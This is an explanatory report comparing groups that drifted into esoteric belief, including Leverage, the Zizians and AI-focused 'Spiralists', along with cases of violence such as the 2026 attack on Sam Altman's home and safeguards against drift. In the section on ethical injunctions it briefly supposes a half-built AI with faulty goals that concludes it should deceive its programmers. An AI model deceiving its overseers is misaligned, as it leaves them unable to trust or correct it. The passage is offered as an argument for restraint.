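| Spear's circle, 1853–54 | A motor giving free power | Spirits designed the motor, which would come alive | No, a new age | No sign of it at the time | Spear | Could the motor drive another machine? It never did | Circle dropped the motor, kept the spirits |
| Martin's group, 1954 | Rescue by flying saucers | Extraterrestrials wrote through Martin's hand | Yes, a flood on a set date | Heavy sacrifices, little control | Martin | The date passed without flood or saucer | Scattered within weeks |
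| Dianetics, 1950–54 | A therapy producing "clears" | Past lives and the immortal thetan | No | Pressure on auditors, not ordinary members | Hubbard | Researchers found no benefit and no hidden memories | Became a church |
| Warwick group, 1990s | Runaway markets and machines | Numbered demons, a traumatized Earth | Yes, a meltdown before 2012 | No | Land, after Plant left | The year 2012 passed | Broke up; accelerationists kept the economics |
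| Leverage, 2011–19 | Techniques for changing minds | Mind reading, contagious "intention objects" | No | Yes | Anders | Freeman proposed one; no result reported | Broke up; a small successor remains |
| Zizians, to 2025 | Superhuman AI | Two people, good or not, in each brain | Yes, an AI takeover | Some signs, thin evidence | LaSota, according to the authorities | A sleep laboratory could have run one | Six deaths, trials pending |
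| Spiralists, 2025–26 | Conscious chatbots | Signs that only user and chatbot can read | No, a vague new era | No | None | Other chatbots read the signs differently | Half the tracked accounts went quiet |

Esoteric belief appears in every row because the cases were selected for it. Otherwise, the groups have less in common than the word "cult" suggests. Three expected the present world to end soon, only Leverage clearly took over much of its members' lives, and the Spiralists had no leader.

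All the cases involved a method that could always produce another answer. Spear could ask his spirits, and Martin could sit down and write. An auditor could ask for an earlier memory, the Warwick group could reduce any date to a single digit, and Leverage's staff could try again to read a colleague's mind. LaSota could explain a friend's death by a conflict between two halves of a brain. A chatbot replies to every message. In several cases the method came before the strangest beliefs. Auditors were asking patients to recall childhood accidents before anyone reported a past life, and Leverage's staff had relied on inner feelings as evidence for years before some of them feared demons.

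That pattern is suggestive, but this report includes all seven groups because something went wrong in them, and a trait they share may be just as common among groups nobody writes about. Suppose that 1,000 groups form around a technology and 200 of them share a house. Ten groups drift, including six that share a house. The drift rate is 3 percent for house-sharing groups (6 of 200) and 0.5 percent for the others (4 of 800). House-sharing groups are six times as likely to drift, yet 194 of the 200 do not. Someone who studied only the ten that drifted could not calculate either rate.

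These numbers are invented because nobody has collected real ones. The next best approach is to look for groups that had the supposed risk factors but did not drift toward esoteric belief.

### The atomic scientists of 1945

After the bombing of Hiroshima, many of the people who had built the bomb in the Manhattan Project thought that civilization might not survive it. *A peril and a hope* (Smith, 1965) summarizes their case that no country could keep a monopoly on the bomb, no effective defense against it existed, and an arms race would probably destroy civilization. Albert Einstein, who chaired their movement's fundraising committee, wrote in 1946, with an urgency that few AI safety researchers exceed, that "mankind's destiny is being decided today, now, this moment."

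*The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) describes a movement made up largely of young working scientists. The leaders of the wartime laboratories mostly stayed out of it. The members kept quiet for two months at the War Department's request. In October 1945 they learned of the May-Johnson Bill, which they believed would put atomic research under military control, and by the end of the month they had founded a national federation in Washington.

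The atomic scientists lobbied, lectured, spoke on the radio and published a book, *One World or None*. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, groups as different as the Farm Bureau and the League of Women Voters backed them. The bill they opposed had failed by December 1945. In August 1946 Congress instead passed the McMahon Act, which put atomic energy under civilian control. By 1948 the Federation of American Scientists had nearly 2,500 members, according to its *Our History*.

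The scientists then failed to achieve their main goal, international control of the bomb, when negotiations at the United Nations deadlocked after a few years. Spear's circle or Martin's might have responded by announcing that the nations had been reconciled on some invisible plane, but the scientists got discouraged. They also faced accusations of communism, and in 1946 one of their organizations fired its director over suspected communist influence. By 1950 money and political troubles had ended the movement, although the federation survived.

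The atomic scientists were not especially modest. The Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* describes some of them as in effect arguing for world government. Critics kept asking them to stick to established scientific facts, and Drueding writes that the scientists were either unable or unwilling to separate those facts from their politics. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, later accused his colleagues and himself of "the pride of thinking we knew what was good for man". But a senator or a rival physicist could dispute everything the scientists said, and they also argued with each other.

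The comparison with AI has a weakness, because the bomb already existed and anyone could see photographs of what it had done. The Soviet Union confirmed the first of the scientists' warnings by testing its own bomb in August 1949. People who fear superintelligence are arguing about a machine nobody has built, so they must wait longer to learn whether they are wrong. Most of the atomic scientists could also go back to physics, whereas some of the people in Leverage or the Zizians had little to return to.

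### High stakes

Critics of AI safety most often cite belief in overwhelming stakes as the risk factor, but it is a poor predictor of drift. The atomic scientists held that belief and did not drift. Hubbard's customers mostly wanted relief from headaches and anxieties, and they ended up believing in past lives.

High stakes can still make a bad group worse. Several of Brennan's interviewees from groups around the rationalist community singled out consequentialism, the view that only results make an act right or wrong. By this account, Brent Dill, who led the Burning Man camp Black Lotus, convinced some followers that he would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, which implied that they should spend any amount of time, money and emotional energy on curing him. Anyone who can connect a demand to the survival of humanity can use the same reasoning, and a weaker connection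 is enough when the stakes are larger.

Brennan also describes people who believe that AI may soon kill everyone and who lack the skills to do anything about it. If they blame their own depression or procrastination, fixing their minds starts to look like a way to save the world, and they will put up with a lot from anyone who offers to do it. A public argument about AI could plausibly lead to a ten-hour session about someone's feelings in this way, but only if people have nothing useful to do. The atomic scientists did, since a young chemist could always write to a congressman or give a talk to a women's club. Mike Blume, who once got out of bed each morning for the sake of the universe, is now a programmer who donates to AI safety and global health charities.

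### Tests that a group can fail

The groups inside Leverage did better when they had an outside goal, but the seven cases suggest that having a public test is not enough to protect a group. Spear's motor, Martin's flood and Land's meltdown were among the clearest public tests in the table, and all three failed.

Two further conditions seem to matter. First, failure must deprive the group of something that a new story cannot replace. A cryptocurrency company like the one that came out of Leverage eventually runs out of money if nobody wants its product, whereas Spear's followers went straight on to an electric ship after a failure. Second, the test must be relevant to the belief in question. Building a desert camp did not test Dill's theory of human selfishness.

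With those conditions added, the lack of an outside test is the best supported of the eight factors. This risks circularity, because drift by definition means moving to claims that outsiders cannot check. Avoiding it requires establishing whether the lack of a test came before the drift. The closest thing to an experiment is the contrast within Leverage between the practical groups and the inward-looking ones. They shared a founder, buildings and a pool of recruits, although nobody assigned people to them at random.

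### Groups that study their own members

Dianetics, Leverage and the Zizians all made their members' minds a main subject of study, and many Spiralists spent months exploring their inner lives with a chatbot. When Brennan asked people from troubled groups about daily life, one recalled "really tense ten-hour conversations" about whether eating the last chip was a sign of wanting to let down one's comrades. Someone from a group that functioned well described writing posts, helping a person immigrate, and once scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok.

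The contrast comes from interviewees who already knew how their groups had turned out, and people who were hurt remember the tense conversations best. Cause may also run the other way, since a group that is falling apart has more to talk about. And plenty of people, such as group therapists and meditation teachers, study minds for a living without coming to believe in demons.

They differ from Leverage partly in how long the sessions last and partly in who takes part. The Center for Applied Rationality's volunteers went home after about an hour. In a ten-hour session among housemates, the only people who can confirm a theory about someone's hidden motives are those who already believe it. So this factor is probably a special case of the previous one. Outside tests of introspection are hard to come by, and a group that works on nothing else will lack them unless it deliberately seeks them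 out.

It is not necessary for drift either. The Warwick group was interested in numbers and markets, and Martin's followers were mostly waiting for a flying saucer.

### Living together and keeping secrets

The Manhattan Project was isolated and secretive, but its staff left with strong political opinions and did not drift toward esoteric belief. Thousands of people at Los Alamos lived behind a fence with their colleagues, under false or missing addresses, and the army discouraged them from discussing their work even with each other. Benton House, also a group house, stayed functional.

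Shared housing matters more for how badly people get hurt. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows members of many such groups, told Brennan that people often have very different experiences in the same organization, and that a major difference is whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave. Some researchers who had relied on Leverage for nearly everything felt helpless after they left.

Secrecy, too, rarely starts the drift. Spiralists post their manifestos on any forum that allows them, Spear's helpers announced the living motor in a newspaper, and Hubbard introduced his secret courses about a decade after past lives had become part of the teaching. But secrecy keeps a mistake going once a group has made it. According to Brennan, Leverage's troubled groups could not see what the others were doing and grew paranoid about sabotage, including sabotage by demons.

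Outsiders can add to the isolation without meaning to. Brennan writes that people from Leverage found it hard to make small talk at rationalist parties because they kept having to justify or apologize for where they worked. They went to fewer parties, and so lost contact with some of the people best placed to challenge beliefs such as the idea that demons had caused a rash.

### Experts, leaders and vulnerable recruits

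Jessica Taylor, the former MIRI researcher who wrote about her own breakdown, told Brennan that rationalists tend to think society is badly wrong about AI and about how to find the truth. Some then try to work everything out for themselves and aren't good enough at it. Others look for someone who seems to know better. "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities," she said.

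This describes several of the groups well, but distrust of experts is far too common to predict much. Millions of people distrust doctors and never join such a group. Distrust is also sometimes justified. Brennan points out that rationalists worried about COVID-19 while many others were saying that masks did not work, and were among the first to warn about AI. The atomic scientists distrusted the generals on atomic policy, with good reason. It seems to matter more whether people replace the experts with one source that can't be contradicted or with several that can contradict each other.

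The cases give less support than one would expect to the risk factor the press looks for first, a single leader. Spiralism has no leader. Interviewees who knew Leverage insisted to Brennan that no single person was to blame, and that in the worst groups "everyone was a victim and everyone was a perpetrator." In Dianetics, Hubbard adopted the idea of past lives after his customers had started reporting them. Hubbard did exert control, however, and his movement is the only one of the seven that grew into a lasting institution.

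A leader can also do damage without much doctrine. One Black Lotus member thought the camp was wonderful whenever Dill was away. By contrast, several interviewees called Yudkowsky's essays the raw material for a cult. But Brennan says Yudkowsky keeps out of community organizing, spends his time with people who disagree with him, and rarely tells his readers to do anything except read more of his fiction. Brennan belongs to the community those essays founded and may be inclined to think well of him, but nobody has shown that Yudkowsky controls anyone's house, wages or friendships.

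Brennan found that most members of the troubled groups were mentally ill, traumatized, unemployed or barely able to pay Bay Area rents. A disproportionate number were transgender people, whose families often cut them off. One interviewee thinks the early rationalists helped such people become stable and then stopped helping those who came later. Brennan isn't sure, and thinks the community still supports many people and fails many others.

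Vulnerability explains who gets trapped better than it explains which groups drift toward esoteric belief. Hubbard's early followers were mostly middle-class and well educated, Charles Laughead was a university physician, and Leverage hired people with doctorates.

### How common is drift?

Brennan counts "perhaps half a dozen" small groups with very strange beliefs in the rationalist community's history, and says that some seem to have done no harm. Two of the groups ended up dealing with demons.

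Whether that is a lot depends on how common such beliefs are overall. In surveys during the 2010s, LessWrong asked its users how likely it was that anything supernatural exists. The median answer was below 1 percent, but the average was several percent because a small minority gave high figures. Most people who answer the surveys on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, also say they are atheists or agnostics. By contrast, the Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that about three in ten American adults consult astrology, tarot cards or a fortune teller at least once a year, though mostly for fun.

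So esoteric belief is probably rarer among rationalists than among their neighbors, but surveys could miss the most serious cases. People who leave for energy healing or a group like the Zizians are unlikely to fill in the next LessWrong survey. Even if everyone answered, these cases could be too few to notice. Leverage had nearly 45 people at its peak and the Zizians about ten, so in a community of 5,000 the two groups together would make up about 1 percent, and not everyone at Leverage believed in the demons. The share of people with esoteric beliefs also doesn't measure harm, since someone who reads a horoscope for fun is in much less trouble than someone who plans grocery shopping around a colleague's curses.

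One of Brennan's interviewees suspects that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, just "more interestingly dysfunctional". Murder is a crude test of this, but there are data on it. Prosecutors say that members or followers of the Zizians killed four people: Curtis Lind, David Maland and the Zajkos. Americans commit roughly 5 murders a year for every 100,000 people. At that rate, a community of 10,000 would commit about 7.5 murders in fifteen years, and a community of 2,000 would commit 1.5. Well-educated people kill less often than average, which makes four look worse, but nobody knows the size of the community well enough to say by how much.

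The same calculation for the Zizians alone gives a very different result. Ten people would normally commit 0.0015 murders over three years, so four murders is more than 2,500 times the expected number. This ratio is inflated because the group was selected after the killings, but it is still a reason to look for the danger in the particular group rather than in the thousands of people who had read the same essays.

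### When groups turn violent

Most millenarian groups never hurt anyone, including most of those that expect a catastrophe, because they leave the destruction to God or to events. Wessinger sorted the exceptions into three types in a study published in 2000:

- **Assaulted groups** come under attack because outsiders think they are dangerous. Her best-known example is the Branch Davidians near Waco, Texas, where a federal raid and siege in 1993 ended in about eighty deaths.
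- **Fragile groups** start the violence themselves, against members or outsiders, because they fear that their ultimate goal is slipping away. The cause may be pressure from outside, but often it is the leader's own failures.
- **Revolutionary groups** believe that they must fight to bring about the new world. She includes the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge.

Groups can belong to more than one type or move between them. The scheme is useful because it draws attention to what is happening between a group and its surroundings, which someone who reads only the doctrine would miss.

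Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religion that grew out of a yoga class in the 1980s, is the most alarming of her fragile groups, and it matters here because it recruited scientists. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, foretold a nuclear war that his followers would survive. In 1989 members murdered a lawyer, his wife and their baby son because the lawyer was helping families get their relatives out. The next year Asahara and 24 followers ran for parliament, and all of them lost. Aum turned increasingly to weapons. Its chemists made the nerve gas sarin and released it in Matsumoto in 1994, killing eight people. In March 1995, expecting a police raid, members released it on the Tokyo subway, killing at least thirteen people and injuring thousands.

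Aum's chemists had a strict outside test, whether their sarin worked, and they passed it. They could also see that their attempts at germ weapons failed. Neither result tested their beliefs about Asahara. Some of them wore caps of electrodes that were supposed to reproduce his brain waves. He taught that an enlightened master could kill people for their own spiritual benefit, and that only the master could judge when this was so. Scientific training evidently does not carry over by itself to claims that a scientist has agreed not to test.

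The founders of Heaven's Gate, Marshall Applewhite and Bonnie Nettles, taught that a spacecraft would take believers aboard in their living bodies. After Nettles died of cancer in 1985, Applewhite concluded that she had gone ahead without her body and that the others might have to do the same. Members later came to believe that a craft was following the comet Hale-Bopp, and they reportedly returned a telescope because it showed the comet but not the craft. In March 1997 Applewhite and 38 followers killed themselves in a rented house near San Diego, believing that the craft was coming for them.

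Charles Laughead had reinterpreted the prophecy in much the same way after Martin's saucers failed to come, and in 1954 this was a harmless way to save face. In Heaven's Gate, it removed the only part of the prophecy that required everyone to stay alive. Reinterpreting a failed prediction as an invisible event usually calms a group, but the result depends on what that event requires of believers.

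The Zizians fit Wessinger's types only roughly. By 2025 they had few friends and were in legal trouble, like a fragile group. If agents provoked the Vermont shooting, as the defense may argue, the case would also partly resemble those of assaulted groups, but no court has ruled on that. Brennan is convinced that the violence followed directly from the group's belief in always escalating, which its members had defended long before they had weapons. Part of the evidence is that Maximilian Snyder, who is charged with killing Lind, seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so nobody would have had much chance to coerce him. But prosecutors also allege an ordinary motive, silencing a witness, and Snyder has pleaded not guilty.

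### The attack on Sam Altman's home

A person can also take up a group's fears without taking part in the group. Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It set a gate on fire and injured nobody. Less than an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. He had allegedly hit the glass doors with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside.

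The Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that the suspect was carrying a document about "our impending extinction" that also threatened Altman. California charged him with the attempted murders of Altman and a security guard, and with attempted arson. Federal prosecutors added explosives and firearms charges. He has pleaded not guilty in the state case. His public defender called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

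His writing had become more violent over the preceding months. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes his essay "A Eulogy for Man", in which he compared building AI to a weaker civilization meeting a stronger one that conquers it. Readers can dispute that analogy, so it involves no drift toward esoteric belief. In the same essay, he praised a "Warrior" willing to die and kill for ideas. KRDO, an American broadcaster, reports that he also discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of a podcast, a reference to the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare.

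Some commentators called him an activist for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he joined the group's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. Moderators considered one ambiguous and warned him. The Decoder quotes a December post, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act," and says that a moderator replied that calls for violence would lead to a ban.

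PauseAI says that he held no role, attended no events and received no support, and that it banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, which is routine with a ban, but stopped on realizing that investigators might need them. Stop AI, a separate protest group, also says he was never a member (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). These are the groups' own accounts, but nothing in the public record contradicts them.

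PauseAI also argues that peaceful movements make such attacks less likely, because the alternative is "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". The case can't confirm that, because he had access to a peaceful movement for two years and took no part in its campaigns. But it does fit the pattern among people who drift into dysfunctional groups, who often believe the stakes are enormous and have found nothing ordinary to do about them.

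It is still unclear whether he acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026), citing the *San Francisco Chronicle*, reports that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. He had spent that night in Redding, in northern California, and nobody has said why. Even if he had a helper, that would not make it a group attack, and no report links the caller to any organization.

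His lawyer says that he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time and is now receiving treatment. The latest news is from July, in ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The court heard that his diagnosis would qualify him for diversion, which offers some defendants treatment instead of prosecution, but the defense was not pursuing it for the time being. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

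## Safeguards and the evidence for them

A PauseAI moderator warned Daniel Moreno-Gama about calls for violence four months before he allegedly set fire to Sam Altman's gate. The warning was sensible, but it could have little effect on a man the group knew only from its chat server.

People have proposed many other ways to keep individuals and groups from going wrong. Nobody seems to have tested any of them by introducing it in some groups but not others and comparing how many drifted toward esoteric belief. Comparisons between cases support a few, and the rest rely on the judgement of people who know such groups well.

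### What one person can do

Brennan has advice for anyone worried about joining a dysfunctional group:

- Keep work, housing and therapy separate.
- Have several circles of friends, including some outside the community.
- Do things that have an outside measure of success.
- Be wary if long, tense conversations about members' feelings crowd out the rest of your life.
- Before believing something because everyone around you does, check the argument or ask someone whom nobody in the group introduced to you.
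- Distrust long, abstract chains of reasoning, especially if they conclude that you may hurt people or that nothing else matters.
- Be careful about joining a high-demand group if you have nowhere else to go.

The advice about outside measures has the best support, because the practical teams at Leverage Research did better than the inward-looking ones. The case for separating work, housing and therapy is weaker, because members of Benton House lived together and came to no obvious harm. The danger seems greater when one organization is employer, landlord and therapist, because someone can then lose all three over a single quarrel.

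The advice about friends is based on judgement. Brennan reasons that four people who already believe something absurd can make it seem as if "everyone" agrees, if they keep critics away.

Long arguments deserve suspicion because each added step is another chance for error. If an argument has ten independent steps and each is 90 percent likely to be right, the whole argument has about a 35 percent chance of holding (0.9¹⁰). But mathematicians trust proofs with hundreds of steps because other people check each one. The case for AI risk is also a chain of reasoning with an enormous conclusion, so anyone who rejected all such arguments would ignore the risk. Suspicion of long arguments works better as a limit on action. A 35 percent chance of disaster is a good reason to do research or lobby a government, but not to hurt someone.

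Most of this advice is hardest to follow for the people who need it most. Someone whose family has cut them off and who can't afford rent may have only one group willing to take them in.

### Rules against one's own reasoning

Yudkowsky proposed a stricter safeguard in his 2008 essay *Ethical Injunctions*, now on the site Read the Sequences. An ethical injunction is a rule against doing something even when you have concluded that it is right. For example, he argues that you should never murder an innocent person who has helped you, because you are far more likely to have made a mistake than to have found a real exception.

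Suppose killing is justified in one situation out of 10,000. A person always recognizes that situation but also wrongly sees a justification in 1 percent of the others. That person will conclude about 101 times that killing is justified, and will be right once. These numbers are invented, but most such conclusions will be wrong whenever real exceptions are much rarer than errors.

Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect errors. People run on "corrupted hardware", so a plan to rob banks for the greater good probably serves the robber. Some acts also go disastrously wrong for reasons nobody included in the calculation. He expected clever readers to reply that they could allow for both problems and recalculate, but he answers that they would be using the same faulty mind. He compares this to a half-built AI with the wrong goals. If it concludes that it should deceive its programmers, it ought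 to shut down at once, because its faulty goals would also distort any attempt to reconsider.

Yudkowsky had also published a series in 2007 on why groups become cultish, which included his essay on evaporative cooling. The Zizians nevertheless came out of the community that read him most closely. One reason is that readers can ignore an essay's advice. Yudkowsky also did not set absolute rules. He describes Norwegian saboteurs who sank a ferry to keep heavy water from the Nazi nuclear program, without warning a watchman who had helped them. Eighteen people died, and he writes that he "can't say a word against it".

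The Zizians' policy of always escalating was itself a rule to follow whatever the consequences. Such a rule protects people only if it forbids harm. Anyone can obey a ban on murder by doing nothing, but a duty to fight back requires violence.

Nobody can count the readers these essays stopped, so the Zizian case does not prove the essays useless. Brennan still recommends that rationalists talk more about such rules.

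### Complaints, jobs and ways out

A community can also give people somewhere to report harm. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences, has a community health team that takes such reports. The team renamed itself *Community Health and Special Projects* in 2023.

That year, seven women told TIME about misconduct in effective altruism, from harassment to sexual assault, and several described a "cult-like" dynamic. One account concerned a director of the British arm of Effective Ventures (EV), CEA's parent organization. A member of the health team had known of a complaint about him since 2021 but did not tell the British board until after the article appeared. He resigned, and EV's boards hired a law firm to investigate. The boards concluded that he had caused substantial harm, some of which he should have foreseen. He called his actions "wrong and harmful".

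The team was in a weak position because it worked for an organization that the director helped govern. The boards now consult the team before appointing directors. They also published their conclusions but withheld some evidence to protect witnesses. Withholding evidence is a drawback of any confidential channel, because outsiders cannot fully judge whether the channel treated either side fairly.

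A second case shows how an employer can bypass the team. In *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, Fran (2026) writes that a colleague at CEA circulated a document about her that included a sexualized description of her rape, which was unrelated to work. She says senior leaders received the document and did nothing to protect her for about nine months. She messaged the health team, and she understood that it had tried to help until CEA told it to leave the matter to human resources.

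CEA's legal staff then conducted interviews, and an outside lawyer found that the document was harassment. Fran resigned and appealed to the board. The board's investigator found sexual harassment and said that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Robinson, CEA's chief executive, apologized for "action and inaction taken by people at CEA, including me".

The more independent inquiry reached the stronger finding, which is modest evidence that independence helps. Fran had also told the board that she would write publicly, and she cannot tell whether that or the inquiry's independence produced the change. Neither case involved esoteric belief, but someone who reports a founder's strange methods would face the same obstacles.

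Brennan also wants communities to be honest about how few people will get jobs in AI safety, and to stop treating lives spent on other things as pointless. Some of those who keep trying are rejected repeatedly or move from one small grant to another, and the unlucky ones join a dysfunctional group. The advice is based on interviews, and it could discourage a few people who would have done good work, although telling everyone the true odds seems fair.

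There is better evidence on how to treat people who have already joined a group. *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* (Barker, 2011) describes how Barker followed more than a thousand people who attended residential workshops of the Unification Church (the "Moonies") around London in 1979. About 90 percent did not join, and most of those who did left within two years, so fewer than one in twenty of the original guests remained.

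Some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they gave up their beliefs. Barker reports that the children often returned to the group more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents. Parents may have been most likely to do this to the most determined converts, which would make deprogramming look more harmful than it was. Still, parents who only stayed in touch had good odds of seeing their children leave.

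Making it easy to leave is not enough to keep a group safe. *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (Wessinger, 1998) reports that Heaven's Gate encouraged doubters to go and even gave them money. Leaving was good for the doubters, but it meant fewer people remained to object when Applewhite proposed mass suicide.

### What organizations can do

An outside board is useful if it can overrule the founder and hears from staff directly. CEA's case supports this, but the case of the EV director shows that the problem can be on the board itself. Therapists already accept that they should not treat people they employ, and limits on psychological treatment of staff follow the same principle. The Center for Applied Rationality's one-hour sessions with outside volunteers compare well with Leverage's marathon sessions between colleagues.

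Publishing work lets outsiders find mistakes in it, and an organization can also publish a list of its own mistakes. *Our mistakes*, by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), admits, for example, that CEA's 2018 handbook emphasized the long-term future and said little about why many members prioritize global health or animals. The list is useful and takes little effort, but CEA chooses what goes on it.

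Dated predictions help only if somebody acts when they fail. The Missoula sect set twenty dates and kept its leader after the predictions failed. The AI Futures Project grades its forecasts in public and changes them for stated reasons, which is more useful than only setting dates.

### What the FBI learned from Waco

Governments usually become involved when a group may have broken the law, and by then a mistake can kill people. In February 1993 agents of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms raided the Branch Davidians' home near Waco, and people died on both sides. The FBI then besieged the building for 51 days. On 19 April it sent in armored vehicles and tear gas, and most of those inside died in a fire.

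The government asked sociologist Nancy Ammerman to review the advice its agents had received. Ammerman (1993), in *Report to the Justice and Treasury Departments*, found that the ATF had consulted no scholars, although professors at Baylor University, in Waco, had studied the group for years. The Justice Department's *Report to the Deputy Attorney General on the Events at Waco, Texas* lists experts on religion and cults among the FBI's advisers, but Ammerman found none whom social scientists would recognize as an expert on such movements.

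David Koresh, the group's leader, had prophesied that enemies would surround his followers and kill them. On 5 March two of the FBI's own analysts warned that every show of force confirmed the prophecy, and they soon suggested pulling back to show his followers that he was wrong. The commanders on site trusted the tactical teams more than the analysts and increased the pressure.

In a radio broadcast, the Bible scholars James Tabor and Phillip Arnold used the Book of Revelation to argue that the Davidians did not have to die yet. On 14 April Koresh wrote that he would come out after finishing a book on the seven seals of Revelation. Wessinger thinks he meant it, because a survivor carried out a disk containing the first part. The FBI moved in on 19 April. Ammerman doubts whether any strategy would have persuaded most of the group to leave.

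The FBI handled its next long siege, in 1996, differently. It surrounded the Montana Freemen, an armed group that rejected the federal government, and consulted several scholars, including Wessinger. They advised it to keep the siege low-key, use mediators who understood the group's beliefs, and offer terms members could accept without giving up their cause. *Grey Sunset* (Kubic and Meacham, 2016), by two former FBI agents, describes how the last of sixteen people surrendered peacefully after 81 days.

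Wessinger is not a neutral judge of this advice, and other factors also helped end the Freemen siege. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI Found Rightists Key to Ending Montana Standoff* credits right-wing mediators, whom the FBI flew in. Using them fits the scholars' advice, but the FBI also increased the pressure from the 71st day, according to the newspaper's *'Freemen' Surrender, Ending 81-Day Standoff*. The siege had also not begun with a deadly raid, and the Freemen had no prophet who had told them to expect death. The comparison suggests that patience helped, but two sieges are too few to show how much.

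Scholars from the American Academy of Religion have since advised the FBI's crisis unit and helped train agents, according to Religion News Service's *FBI and religion scholars reflect on relationship long after Branch Davidian crisis*. But an FBI official said people now turn violent faster, which leaves less time to ask for advice. Distrust of the FBI also persists. The scholar Steven Weitzman said many African Americans still think about the bureau's campaign against Martin Luther King Jr.

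### The work of Inform

Barker founded Inform, a British information charity, in 1988 because she thought misinformation was hurting families. When she said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 Moonies, listeners called in to insist there were hundreds. According to CDAMM, an online dictionary of millenarian movements, Inform answers questions from relatives, former members, journalists and officials, and talks to both the movements and their critics. Opponents of cults have called Barker a "cult apologist". In 2024 two Inform staff members joined a police working group on abuse linked to beliefs about witchcraft and spirit possession.

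Inform's funding is less secure than its reputation. Its *Annual Report and Accounts for the Year Ended 31st March 2025* (2025) lists income of £33,757, down from £120,793 the year before, and spending of £72,879. One government contract provided about four-fifths of the income. A grant from the John Templeton Foundation covers its work until November 2027.

Nobody has measured whether families who call Inform fare better than those who don't. Barker's research supports Inform's approach of giving relatives information and letting them decide what to do. But Inform studies religions, so it might not notice a research nonprofit until its members had started using religious language, such as talk of demons.

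### Which safeguards would have helped at Leverage?

Leverage's history offers several points at which someone could have intervened.

| Stage | What went wrong | Possible safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early years | Staff used the same inner feelings to diagnose a problem and to confirm the cure | Measure behavior, using strangers as subjects | Slower work; some favorite techniques would fail |
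| By 2016 | Colleagues led each other through sessions with severe side effects | Outside therapists and an ethics committee | Months of delay, and perhaps the end of the program |
| 2015–2018 | Staff came to believe they could read minds | Write readings down separately, or use Freeman's wall | An afternoon, and perhaps a funder |
| July 2018 | Anders rebuked Crotteau for a safety warning | A board able to stop the work | Less freedom for the founder |
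| Late 2018 | Subgroups feared contagious "intention objects" | Homes and friends outside; no secrecy between groups | Bay Area rents; slower teamwork |

The mind-reading test was the easiest to run, but staff could have blamed a failure on "incompatible intentions", as they had before. The result would have mattered more if a funder had made further money depend on it. Separate housing would have come too late in 2018, when people were already afraid of their colleagues. Leverage would have had to choose it years earlier, when sharing a building seemed like a sensible way to save money.

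An ethics committee would probably have had the best chance of preventing harm at Leverage. It could have acted without deciding whether Connection Theory was true, because Leverage's own recruiters were already warning people about depression and paranoia. American rules require such review mainly for federally funded research, so a private nonprofit could skip it. Restricting the research would have had a real downside, since psychology was Leverage's main project and Nevin Freeman, among others, says charting helped him. A committee might have allowed short sessions with outside volunteers and banned ten-hour ones between housemates.

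### What safeguards cost

Warning a group can isolate it further. Ammerman writes that people under siege bond more closely with their leader and lose access to information that might contradict him. Social disapproval can also isolate people, on a smaller scale. People from Leverage stopped going to parties where they had to defend their employer. Brennan advises friends of someone in a troubled group to keep up ordinary conversation, without attacking the group or making the person justify it.

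But silence also does harm, because new recruits need to know what happened to earlier ones. An account with specific details, such as how long the sessions lasted or who owned the house, informs recruits and gives members claims they can respond to. Wessinger adds that scholars should not give groups "clean bills of health" either, and cites Aum Shinrikyo as a warning.

Most new religious groups die out quietly, as Ammerman notes, so heavy intervention would mostly affect groups that would have disappeared anyway. It would also limit people's freedom to live and worship as they like.

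Conformity also has drawbacks. Brennan notes that anyone who wants better results than other people must do something different from them, as rationalists did early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Some safeguards require little conformity, since a person can hold an unpopular view and still let a stranger test it. Trusting common sense requires much more, and common sense is sometimes cruel. If John Murray Spear had deferred to respectable opinion, he would never have built his motor, but he might also never have helped Lucy Faggins claim her freedom. Testing whether the motor could turn a coffee mill would have counted against the motor without discouraging him from helping her.
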